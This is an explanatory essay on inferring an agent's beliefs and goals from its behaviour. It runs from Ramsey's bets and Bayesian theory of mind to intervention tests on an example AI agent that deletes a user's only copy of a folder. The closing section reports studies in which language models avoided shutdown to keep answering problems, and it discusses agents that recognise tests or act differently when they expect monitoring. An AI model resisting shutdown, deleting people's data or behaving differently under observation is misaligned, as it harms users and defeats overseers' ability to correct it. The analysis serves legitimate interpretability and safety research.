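Behaviour can reveal both an agent's goal and its beliefs if we assume something about how the agent chooses. The oldest method assumes that the agent bets consistently, and it separates values from probabilities by varying what the agent can win or lose.

### Measuring values and probabilities with bets

The philosopher Frank Ramsey described this method in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. He started from an event that the agent doesn't care about in itself and thinks as likely as not, such as a coin landing heads. To check that the agent thinks so, we offer it a better prize for heads and a worse one for tails, and then the reverse. If it has no preference between the two, it treats heads and tails as equally likely. Bets on the coin then show how much the agent values different outcomes. Once we know that, bets on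 other events show how likely it thinks they are.

Two such bets would tell A from B in the disk-space example. We can combine coin tosses to get almost any chance *q*. In the first bet, somebody loses the only copy of their work with chance *q*, and otherwise the agent finishes its job without harming anyone. Declining is worth 0 and accepting is worth (1 − *q*) − *q* × *h*. A, with an *h* of 2, accepts if *q* is below 1/3, while B, with an *h* of 0.1, accepts if *q* is below about 0.91. In the second bet, the agent chooses between winning a prize if the folder turns out to hold the only copy and winning the same prize with chance *q*. A bets on the folder only if *q* is below 0.05, while B bets on it if *q* is below 0.95.

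Both agents have to believe the offers are real. An agent that thinks the first gamble is only an exercise, and that nobody will lose anything, will accept it at any *q* and seem to care even less than B does.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage did without the special starting event. He considered preferences among acts, where an act gives an outcome in each possible state of the world. He proved that if these preferences obey certain axioms, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. The preferences then determine its probabilities uniquely, and its utilities apart from their zero point and unit. According to one axiom, the sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same outcome in some states, the choice between them should not depend on what that outcome is.

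People sometimes violate this axiom, and then no probabilities fit their choices. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which implies they give black a probability below 1/3. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which implies they give black a probability above 1/3. An observer who sees both choices can at least tell that the method has failed.

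### When the value of the prize depends on the event

Ramsey's and Savage's methods also assume that the prizes are worth the same to the agent whether or not the event occurs, and this assumption can fail without warning.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a folder holds the only copy of somebody's work, and we let it bet either that the folder does or that it does not, with an hour of extra computing time as the prize. If the folder does hold the only copy, the agent will have to find another way to free disk space, so the extra hour is worth four times as much to it. Betting that the folder holds the only copy is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and betting that it does not is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The agent is indifferent between the bets, so it looks as if it thinks the chance is 0.5.

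Suppose an agent thinks an event has a 0.2 chance of happening, but values every prize four times as much if it does. The agent still obeys all of Savage's axioms, and it makes exactly the same choices as an agent that thinks the chance is 0.5 and values prizes equally either way. The bets reveal only the product of probability and value. Savage's theorem gives a unique probability only because it assumes that a prize's value doesn't depend on whether the event happens.

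This could make a mistaken agent look indifferent. Suppose the same agent gives the owner's loss a weight *h* of 1.4, more than it gives to finishing the job. It deletes the folder because 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28, which is below 0.3. An investigator who concluded from the bets that *p* is 0.5 will infer that *h* is below 0.6, and so that the agent cares more about its job than about the owner's loss.

Robert Aumann raised this problem in a letter to Savage in 1971. He described a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man may prefer to bet on her survival, whatever he thinks her chances are, because money would mean little to him without her.

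In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed a remedy, which is to also consider how the agent would choose if the event had a stated probability. If we told our agent to suppose that the chance was 0.5, it would bet that the folder holds the only copy, since 0.5 × 4 is more than 0.5 × 1. It would be indifferent only at a stated chance of 0.2, which shows that the prize is worth four times as much to it if the folder holds the only copy. Its indifference between the real bets then shows that its actual probability is 0.2. The remedy assumes that the agent has the same values in imaginary choices as in real ones. This is doubtful for a language model, which might describe what a considerate agent would choose and then do something else.

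We could also look for a prize whose value doesn't depend on the folder, but to recognise one, we would already need to know something about what the agent wants.

### Inferring beliefs and desires from a plan

Most agents we want to diagnose have not made any bets. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) uses ordinary movements instead. In its example, Harold walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have wanted a book and wrongly believed the library was open, or he may have been nearly sure it was closed but needed the book so badly that he went anyway. If he was carrying a book due the next day, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the drop box.

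Their method considers many combinations of a belief and a desire. For each combination, it calculates how likely a fairly rational agent would be to act as this one did, and then applies Bayes' rule:

*P*(belief, desire | actions) ∝ *P*(actions | belief, desire) × *P*(belief, desire).

The last term is the prior, the probability that the observer gave to the combination before seeing the actions.

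In their experiment, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in one spot, but a building hides the other. He walks past the Korean truck until he can see the other spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Walking past the Korean truck suggests that he wanted something else more and thought it might be behind the building. Turning back from the Lebanese truck shows that he wasn't looking for it. The best explanation is that he likes Mexican food most and had hoped to find the Mexican truck, although it never appears.

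Baker and his co-authors used 78 animations of this kind and analysed the ratings of 16 people. The participants rated, on 7-point scales, how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find behind the building. The model matched their judgements substantially better than two simpler versions, one in which the student always knew where the trucks were and another in which what he saw never changed his beliefs.

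In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) added an experiment in which people also had to infer from someone's movements which trucks were there. They report that the model again captured people's judgements accurately. They compared it with a version that had no penalty for walking, because the inference depends on that penalty. If the student enjoyed the walk, we could learn nothing about his taste in food from his going past the Korean truck.

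These experiments show that people reason somewhat like the model, but they can't show that people's conclusions are correct, because the students were animated shapes with no real preferences to check the answers against. The 2017 model also needs a number for how reliably the agent picks its best option, and the researchers chose the value that best fitted the participants' judgements. An investigator would need that number for the agent they are studying, and people's intuitions about a student looking for lunch may be a poor guide to a coding agent.

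The method reveals little about an agent that doesn't plan efficiently. In five of the 2011 animations, the student took a longer route than necessary to look behind the building. No belief or preference in the model made that sensible, so the researchers analysed these animations separately.

Other models allow for particular kinds of bad planning. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, include agents that have false beliefs or give in to temptation. A woman may set out for a vegetarian café, pass a doughnut shop and go in. An observer who assumes consistent planning has to conclude that she wanted doughnuts all along, but one who uses their model can conclude that she prefers the café and gave in to temptation. They also found that people who saw the same choices explained them in similar ways. An investigator could likewise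 include agents like C, which know about a loss and care about it but leave it out when choosing. But with each kind of planner added, every goal can explain the same behaviour in more ways, so the conclusion depends more on the prior.

Some models simplify the problem by excluding false beliefs. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring a goal and a history of beliefs, but assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly, so only the goal and the state of the world remain to be inferred. Under that assumption, A's deletion can only be evidence of a bad goal.

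It is easier to infer a belief when we know the goal, and vice versa. *MMToM-QA* (2024), a set of test questions about people looking for objects in containers, asks about one given the other. If someone is looking for an object and doesn't go back to a container she has passed, she probably doesn't think it is in there. If we don't know what she is looking for, it may instead be that she doesn't want what the container holds.

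### One update, and what it depends on

Suppose that an agent has deleted somebody's folder, and that we think a false belief and indifference to the owner's loss are equally likely explanations. When it is about to delete another folder, we tell it that no other copy exists. Suppose this message stops a mistaken agent 90 per cent of the time and an indifferent one 20 per cent of the time. If the agent stops, the probability that it was mistaken is

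(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

If it carries on, the probability falls to 0.05 / 0.45, or about 0.11.

The arithmetic is simple, but the answer depends heavily on the figures we put in:

| Assumptions | Probability of a mistake after the agent stops |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.82 |
| A mistake had a prior probability of only 0.1 | 0.33 |
| An indifferent agent stops 80 per cent of the time, because it suspects a test | 0.53 |
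| There is a third, equally likely explanation: the agent is indifferent to the loss but afraid of being shut down, and stops 90 per cent of the time | 0.45 |

The last row shows the danger of leaving out an explanation. An investigator who never thought of the third explanation would report 0.82 and could not detect the omission from the agent's response.

Repeating the test may help less than we expect. If the two results were independent, a second stop would raise the probability from 0.82 to 0.95. But an agent that stopped the first time because it recognised a test will probably recognise the next one too. If two explanations predict the same behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann's considerate and malicious accounts of A do, observing more behaviour won't change the odds between them.

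### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

We don't have to infer an agent's goals and beliefs at the same time if we know what it wants in some of its tasks. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) use such tasks to infer how a person thinks the world works. They assume that her actions are nearly optimal given her beliefs, and search for beliefs that make this true. They then use those beliefs to interpret her actions in tasks where they don't know her goal.

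Watching someone do a single task isn't enough to work out what she believes. If she keeps steering the wrong way, we could suppose she believes that every action leads straight to the target, which would make anything she did seem sensible. With several targets, this explanation fails, because she cannot believe that the same action in the same place leads to all of them. Reddy and his co-authors also tried restricting the imagined world, so that the person expects only results that some available action could produce. In simulations, using several tasks made the inferred beliefs more accurate, and so did the restriction when the person's actual beliefs were fairly close to the truth.

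They also tested whether the method could recover goals from simulated users with false beliefs. A standard method that assumed true beliefs failed. A method that inferred goals and beliefs together did better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Their own algorithm can in principle work without known goals, but they found that the beliefs were then usually too hard to learn.

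Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, which gave nine tasks with known goals. The players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity, and the method modelled them as expecting a slower game. The researchers then had software replace each action with one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. Players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. On a 7-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

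However, the players may not have had the beliefs that the method inferred. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know exactly how something works but plan with a simpler model because they can't plan with all that knowledge. Someone with slow reactions would also play as if the game were slower than it is. Explaining the physics would help a player with a false belief but not one with slow reactions.

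The method also fails if the agent's real goal differs from the one we assume. If we assumed that B gave the owner's loss a weight of 2, we would infer from the deletion that *p* was below 0.15, when it was actually 0.95. We would then try to correct a false belief that B never had. It is reasonable to assume that Lunar Lander players wanted to land between the flags, but it is less safe to assume we know a learned agent's goal, because the agent may have a proxy goal.

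### Choosing situations that reveal the goal

If we can instead assume that the agent's beliefs are correct, we can learn its goal by choosing the situations it acts in. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with enough control can learn the value of every state, except for the scale and an added constant, as long as the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

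They first imagine an experimenter who can decide where each action leads. She lets the agent choose between pairs of states until she has found the best and the worst, and assigns them values of 1 and 0. For every other state, she offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. If the state is worth 0.3, the agent accepts a gamble with a 0.5 chance of the best state, refuses one with a 0.25 chance, and accepts one with a 0.375 chance. She keeps narrowing the range this way until she knows the value as precisely as she wants. The gambles serve the same purpose as Ramsey's coin. She can test many states in the same experiment, so about 30 experiments would be enough to value a thousand states to within 0.001.

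Experimenters rarely have that much control, so the paper also considers an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze. An agent that takes the shortest path to square *x* may also value square *y*, which is on the way. By moving the walls, the experimenter can make the agent choose between them. If it chooses *y* 4 steps away over *x* 11 steps away, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.8, then *y* must be worth at least 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21 times as much as *x*.

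Their simulations used mazes of 100 squares, one with a reward of 10, five with a reward of 1 and the rest with none. With only one maze, even the best of the many versions they tried had an average error of more than 5 on the square it got most wrong. They prove that an experimenter who always chooses the maze guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity, and aims to infer a reward that still applies in new tasks.

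All this assumes that the agent plans optimally and understands each new environment. Suppose an agent always thinks its chance of reaching the best state is twice the real chance. It will be indifferent between the state worth 0.3 and a gamble with a real chance of only 0.15, so the experimenter will record a value of 0.15. Similarly, an agent that doesn't notice a new wall may keep heading for *x* and seem not to care about *y*. The agent can be mistaken about any new environment, which is a serious problem when we are trying to detect mistakes.

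Uncertain situations can be especially revealing. In the disk-space example, an agent deletes the folder when *p* is below 0.3/*h*, which is 0.15 for an agent with an *h* of 2 and 0.5 for one with an *h* of 0.6. Both agents delete obvious junk and keep obviously precious folders, but only the second deletes a folder with a *p* of 0.3. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses repeated yes-or-no decisions and proves that it is easier to identify how a person weighs one kind of mistake against another when the decisions are more uncertain. With enough uncertainty, an observer can do this even if the person isn't an optimal decision-maker. To apply this result to the folders, an investigator would still have to know how likely the agent thought each loss was.

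### A large test with assigned motives

To test how well behaviour reveals goals and beliefs, researchers need agents whose goals they already know. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) had the language model Llama 3.1-8B play a text adventure on a grid as one of 36 characters. Each character combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine "belief systems". The model produced 17,400 episodes, of which 10,338 remained after filtering. Starace and Soule then trained neural networks to identify the characters from their behaviour.

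The networks identified the motivation 98 to 100 per cent of the time but the belief system only 34.0 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.

These "belief systems" are moral stances from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, such as Lawful Good and Chaotic Evil, which describe a character's attitude to rules and to other people, not beliefs about what actions will bring about. They resemble *h* in the disk-space example more than *p*, so the study does not measure how well an observer can detect a false belief. It does suggest that we can see an agent's goal much more easily than how much it minds harming others to achieve it.

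Starace and Soule think good behaviour is hard to interpret because a character may help someone out of compassion, to follow a rule, or to keep things in balance. Cruel behaviour has fewer explanations, and the networks did best with Chaotic Evil, at 59.4 per cent.

However, incorrect labels may partly explain the low overall score. The researchers kept only episodes in which the model seemed to act in character, but one of their examples is a Chaotic Evil agent that reports a warden to the authorities after he offers it power over helpless prisoners. That action scored 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with the agent's character. The researchers suggest that the model's safety training often prevented it from choosing the cruellest actions. If so, some of the networks' apparent errors may come from episodes in which the model never adopted the morality they were supposed to detect.

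The results also depended on which model was playing. On episodes from three other language models, the same networks identified the moral stance 11 to 22 per cent of the time and the motivation 59 to 64 per cent of the time. An investigator who has learned to interpret one agent therefore can't assume that the same signs mean the same thing in another.

### Charity as an assumption

An investigator who can't use bets, tasks with known goals or a similar agent to learn from has to rely on general expectations about what agents believe and want. Philosophers call one such expectation charity. Davidson held that we can interpret people only if we assume that most of their beliefs are true and fit together. Otherwise, we could explain anything they did by pairing a strange belief with a strange desire.

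In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis proposed that we should attribute to a person the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given his history and evidence. This can lead to a different verdict from attributing as many true beliefs as possible. Suppose an agent deletes a folder that is wrongly labelled as backed up. If we attribute as many true beliefs as we can, we will say that the agent knew there was no backup and didn't care, whereas if we go by its evidence, we will say that it believed the label.

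Dennett's advice is closer to Lewis's. jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, explains that we start by treating a system as perfectly rational and make allowances where we have to. One rule of thumb is to assume that the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. jbkjr points out that this rule leaves out false beliefs. The rule could easily mislead us about a language model that has a record of the backups in its input but doesn't use it. We would assume that the model knew what the record contained and conclude that it deleted the folder because it didn't care.

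Dennett also suggests starting with desires that nearly everyone has, such as the desires for survival, food and comfort. As jbkjr notes, we can't assume that an AI system wants these things. Nor can we assume that it wants to avoid harming people, although we normally assume this about a colleague who deletes our files.

Interpreting an agent's beliefs charitably therefore tends to put the blame on its goal, and the reverse is true when its goal is interpreted charitably. It is sensible to interpret the incident both ways, because if the verdict changes, it came from the assumption and not from the agent's behaviour.

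### Ignorance, or no fact to know

Even with these assumptions, several combinations of goals and beliefs may fit an agent's behaviour equally well. We may not know which one is right, or there may be no right one.

Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour. But he also thinks that when a system behaves irrationally, or is in circumstances where the usual predictions fail, there may be no fact about exactly what it believes and wants.

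Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is directed towards a goal. One measure they criticise treats a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal. For example, a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese in a maze might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can always describe a goal more specifically, and they see no general way to decide how specific the description should be. They conclude that such a measure captures how well a model fits a system, not what the system's goal really is.

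Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the measure breaks down when agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become impractical. But this shows only that the goals are hard to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

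To support their argument against looking for goals inside a system, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and they take this as a sign that networks do not directly encode their goals. Yet each network had learned a particular task, and testing it on examples from both tasks would normally reveal which one. The result is a reason to be cautious about reading goals from raw weights, but it doesn't show that networks contain no goals to find.

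One reply to Rajcic and Søgaard is that measures of goals can be useful even if they rest on simplifying assumptions. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this view, as long as researchers state the assumptions and use the measures only where appropriate.

To diagnose misbehaviour, an investigator needs to find only the differences in what an agent wants that would affect what it does or how to repair it, not the one true description of its goals. Whether A would ask first after learning that no other copy exists is a matter of fact, even if we never find out. There is also a fact about which repair would work on C and which would work on an agent that gives the loss no weight, even if the two behave identically now. If two descriptions agreed about everything the agent would do, including how it would respond to every repair, we would have no practical reason to choose between them. In the mouse's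 case, we can replace the cheese with other food and see whether it still comes, but once no such change would make a difference, it doesn't matter how specifically we describe its goal.

This reply depends on predicting what the agent would do in situations we haven't observed. In a comment on jbkjr's post, Rohin Shah objects that the fact that certain goals and beliefs fit an agent's past behaviour does not alone give us reason to expect them to fit its behaviour in very different circumstances. jbkjr answers that we can look for goals and beliefs that do fit in new circumstances, but agrees that this requires further assumptions about how the system produces its behaviour.

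## Tests that change a belief or a goal and watch the behaviour

We can assume less about what an agent would do in new circumstances if we can create those circumstances and watch. An intervention test changes one supposed cause of the agent's behaviour, holds the others fixed, and compares what the agent does with and without the change. This is easier with software than with people or animals, because we can run a software agent a thousand times from the same starting state, and it won't remember the earlier runs.

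### Three changes to the folder case

Suppose we recreate the situation in which the agent deleted the folder, using a dummy folder. We first run the agent many times without changing anything, to measure how often it deletes the folder. Then we make one change and run it again.

We might correct the agent's belief about the harm by telling it that no other copy of the folder exists. As we saw at the start, raising *p* to 1 makes A ask for permission, while B still deletes.

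We could also devalue the end by telling the agent that the job hardly matters any more. The value of finishing might then fall from 1 to 0.1, which makes asking worth 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Deleting is worth 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01 to A and 0.09 − 0.095 = −0.005 to B, so both stop deleting. An agent that runs a cleanup command out of habit whenever it sees a disk-full warning keeps running it, because its behaviour didn't depend on the value of finishing.

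We can also attach a second disk, so that the job will finish whatever happens to the folder. Leaving the folder alone is now worth 1, and deleting it is worth 0.90 to A and 0.905 to B, so an agent that deleted the folder only to finish the job will stop. An agent that wants free space for its own sake will keep deleting, much as the keys-and-chests agent kept collecting useless keys. We have to leave the disk-full warning on the screen, because otherwise an agent that deletes out of habit would also stop when its cue disappeared.

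| Agent | Told that no other copy exists | Finishing worth 0.1 | Job certain to finish anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (mistaken) | Asks | Asks | Leaves the folder alone |
| B (indifferent to the loss) | Deletes | Asks | Leaves the folder alone |
| Deletes from habit | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
| Wants free space for its own sake, and gives the loss little weight | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |

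Only the correction distinguishes A from B. The other two changes show whether the agent was pursuing the job at all, which we need to know before we can interpret its response to the correction. An agent that deletes from habit ignores the correction just as B does, but making it give the loss more weight would not help.

Devaluation can make C, the agent whose planner leaves out the loss, look like an agent acting from habit. When finishing is worth 0.1, C values deleting at 0.09 and asking at 0.06, so it deletes. We can tell the two agents apart by making finishing slightly bad, worth −0.1. C then values deleting at −0.09, asking at −0.06 and doing nothing at 0, so it does nothing, while the habitual agent still deletes.

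It is also hard to change how much an agent values finishing a job without changing anything else. Telling the agent that the job no longer matters informs it about what the user wants. An agent that wants a success report for its own sake has no reason to change its behaviour in response, so its behaviour too would look habitual.

### The same tests on animals

Psychologists devised tests like these to find out whether an animal acts to bring about an outcome. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, sets out two criteria that Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed. The belief criterion requires evidence that the animal knows how its action relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion requires evidence that it wants the outcome.

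Devaluation tests the desire by making an outcome less attractive. In an experiment Adams and Dickinson published in 1981, rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind free. After one of the foods, the experimenters gave the rats an injection that made them ill, so they came to dislike that food. Rats that disliked the food they had pressed for then pressed less than rats that disliked the free food. The lever delivered nothing during this test, so the rats could not have been learning then that pressing brought something nasty. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food.

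Long training can remove this sensitivity. Adams reported in 1982 that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses pressed less after devaluation, but rats trained with 500 did not. A coding agent that has run the same cleanup command in thousands of training episodes might likewise keep running it after it stops being useful.

Contingency degradation tests the belief. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual design, which comes from Bernard Balleine and Dickinson. A rat first learns to press a lever for food, and then the experimenters also deliver the food when it has not pressed. A goal-directed rat presses less. Experimenters measure the change with

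Δ*P* = *P*(outcome given the action) − *P*(outcome without the action).

If a press brings food half the time and food never comes otherwise, Δ*P* is 0.5. If food then also comes half the time without a press, Δ*P* falls to 0 and pressing gets the rat no extra food.

Attaching a second disk has the same effect on deletion, because it raises the chance of finishing without deleting. Telling the agent about the missing backup applies the idea to a different belief, one about a side effect of deleting. The standard animal experiments don't test beliefs about side effects, but A and B differ in a belief of this kind.

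According to *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, goal-directed action combines knowledge of what an action causes with the value of the result, and it can go wrong if either part is faulty or if the two are not combined. A has faulty knowledge, B has a faulty value, and C fails to combine the two.

### Guaranteeing the outcome as a test of intention

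*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in terms of guaranteed outcomes. When an agent chooses one action over another, it intends an outcome of the chosen action if the other action would have been just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed. For example, Alice waters her plants with the intention of making them grow, because she would not bother if they were sure to grow anyway.

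In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

Sometimes no single outcome is enough reason to act. Someone may give to charity to help people, impress friends and reduce her taxes, but would keep the money if giving brought only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed either way, would make the alternative action just as good. They count every outcome in that set as intended.

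We can apply this to the folder by comparing A and B with a malicious agent that knows what the folder holds (its *p* is 0.95) and gains 1 from the owner's loss.

| Option | A | B | Malicious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting | 0.80 | 0.805 | 1.85 |
| Asking | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Asking, with finishing made as likely as if it deleted | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Asking, with the loss made as likely as if it deleted | 0.50 | 0.505 | 1.55 |
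| Asking, with both made as likely | 0.80 | 0.805 | 1.85 |

A and B would ask instead of deleting if asking gave them the better chance of finishing, and that alone would be enough, so they intended to finish and did not intend the loss. The malicious agent would switch only if asking also brought about the loss, so it intended both outcomes. The test identifies an agent that wants to do harm, but it does not distinguish A from B. Ward and colleagues aim to capture what lawyers call direct intent. Lawyers also use the term indirect intent, which covers side effects that the agent was almost certain would follow. B would probably meet that standard and A would not, because their beliefs differed.

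The definition refers to the agent's beliefs and values, which we can't observe, so Ward and colleagues add a version that uses only behaviour. We change the real environment so that the outcome is guaranteed whatever the agent does, and see whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every such change and acts differently only when it strictly gains from it. A mistaken agent may not respond optimally. If A doesn't notice the second disk, it will keep deleting, and we would wrongly conclude that it was not trying to finish the job.

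By this test, the CoinRun agent did not intend to get the coin, since it went on to the end of the level even when the coin was right in front of it. The researchers also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call an ambulance and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin, so by the same test it had intended to get the user emergency help.

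But another trial produced a false result. GPT-4 translated a text containing dangerous instructions, but it refused when the user added that he already knew how to do what the text described. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. A likelier explanation is that the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about, when the researchers had meant to change only GPT-4's belief about what the user knew.

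### Two false verdicts

The same thing can happen when we correct an agent's belief about the folder. Suppose A barely believes our message, so that *p* rises from 0.05 only to 0.10. Deleting is then worth 0.9 − 0.20 = 0.70 to A, still more than asking, so A deletes and we conclude it doesn't care. Or suppose B believes the message but also takes it as a sign that someone is watching, and expects a penalty of 0.3 if it deletes. The value of deleting falls to 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.50, so B asks and we conclude it was only mistaken.

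| What the message does | Worth of deleting | Worth of asking | Behaviour | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A believes it | −1.10 | 0.60 | Asks | Mistaken (correct) |
| A barely believes it | 0.70 | 0.60 | Deletes | Indifferent (wrong) |
| B believes it | 0.80 | 0.60 | Deletes | Indifferent (correct) |
| B believes it and expects a penalty | 0.50 | 0.60 | Asks | Mistaken (wrong) |

To guard against the error about A, we should check that the message changed the belief. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, participants learn that tilting a vending machine left or right brings different snacks, and they must show what they know by answering six questions in a row correctly before the experimenters devalue one of the snacks. We could ask the agent how likely it is that another copy exists, using separate runs so that the question can't affect its choice. We could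 also use the bets described earlier.

We could also give the agent stronger evidence, by letting it search the backup records itself or having the owner confirm that there is no other copy. A will stop once *p* reaches 0.15, but no amount of evidence will stop B. If an agent deletes less often as the evidence improves, it probably gives some weight to the loss.

An agent may answer correctly about the folder and still not act on that knowledge. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* reports, as its title indicates, that people with this disorder can know how an action relates to its outcome without acting accordingly. C has the same problem. An agent that passes the knowledge check therefore doesn't have A's fault, but it could have B's or C's.

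To guard against the error about B, we need a comparison message that comes from the same sender in the same tone but has no information about copies. If B stops after that message too, it was not responding to the news about the folder. *Controlling one's world* used a control of this kind with marmosets. Free juice might make a marmoset work less simply because it is less thirsty, so the study compared the effect of giving the animal the same juice it was working for with the effect of giving it a different juice.

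We could also put the fact in a file that the agent finds for itself, with no sign that anybody is monitoring. If B no longer expects a penalty, deleting is worth 0.80 again, so B deletes. A still asks, because it was never responding to a penalty.

Even with these checks, an agent's failure to respond is weaker evidence than a response. *Hierarchical Action Control* warns that demonstrating a habit is not straightforward, although many papers infer one when an animal doesn't respond to a change. The animal may keep behaving the same way out of habit, or because it didn't notice the change.

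### Why language models resisted shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and answered further problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

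A model might resist being shut down because it wants to keep running for its own sake. It might instead want to finish the problems and treat the shutdown as an obstacle, like the robot in one of Ward and colleagues' examples, which resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee. Or it might falsely believe that the user cares more about the problems than about the shutdown.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tried to separate these explanations in a similar environment. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only tried to save its work first.

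| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| The shutdown message arrives without warning | 7% |
| The user says beforehand that the model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The user says that this comes before all other instructions, and explains how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and the model learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

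In the last condition, the model has already finished its task when the shutdown comes, so the shutdown can't stop it from finishing. An agent that wanted to keep running for its own sake would have as much reason to resist as before, but Gemini never did, and neither did o3 or o4-mini in 500 runs each. This is good evidence that the models had resisted mainly in order to finish. It doesn't exclude a weak preference for staying on, because a model that resisted in 0.3 per cent of runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of never resisting in 1,000 runs.

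The results with the clarified instructions are harder to interpret, partly because the instructions explained both what took priority and how to comply. We can't tell how much each explanation contributed. The researchers had explained how to comply because they noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing, believing this was how to accept the shutdown.

It is also unclear whether the new instructions corrected a belief or changed a goal. Suppose that finishing is worth 0.3 more to a model than shutting down. The model thinks there is a chance *r* that the user wants the shutdown to come first, and it gives a weight *d* to following the user's wishes. It resists when *r* × *d* is below 0.3. A confused model might have an *r* of 0.1 and a *d* of 2, and it will comply if a clear instruction raises *r* to 1. A wilful model might have an *r* of 1 and a *d* of 0.2, and it will also comply if an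 emphatic instruction raises *d* to 0.5.

In the discussion under Google DeepMind's post, one commenter argues for something like the wilful model. On this view, the models recognise that avoiding shutdown helps them achieve their goals, but do not think this justifies overriding an explicit order. Another commenter points out that the earlier warning was clear. If you were taking a maths quiz and had been told to let anyone who came for your pen take it, you would not hide the pen.

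One of the researchers answers that the situation was more like an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player might well assume that the announcement is part of the puzzle, and a model that made the same assumption about the shutdown message would have a false situational belief. Gemini's written reasoning gives this some support. It included the question of whether the message was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply, and in 89 per cent of the smaller number of failures after an advance warning.

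Palisade agrees that the resistance comes largely from a drive to complete the task, and denies ever attributing it to a general wish to survive. But it disputes that clear instructions remove the behaviour completely. According to Thorstad, a request to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 per cent when it was told that the request had priority over every other instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* instead reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter prompting. Palisade varied both the wording and the position of the instruction, which may explain the discrepancy.

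In its own environment, Google DeepMind found that its wording also worked better than Palisade's, and it takes this as further evidence that the models are very sensitive to how people instruct them. But anyone who tries enough wordings can probably find one that removes a given behaviour. Finding one shows how to prevent the behaviour in one setting, but only partly explains why it occurred.

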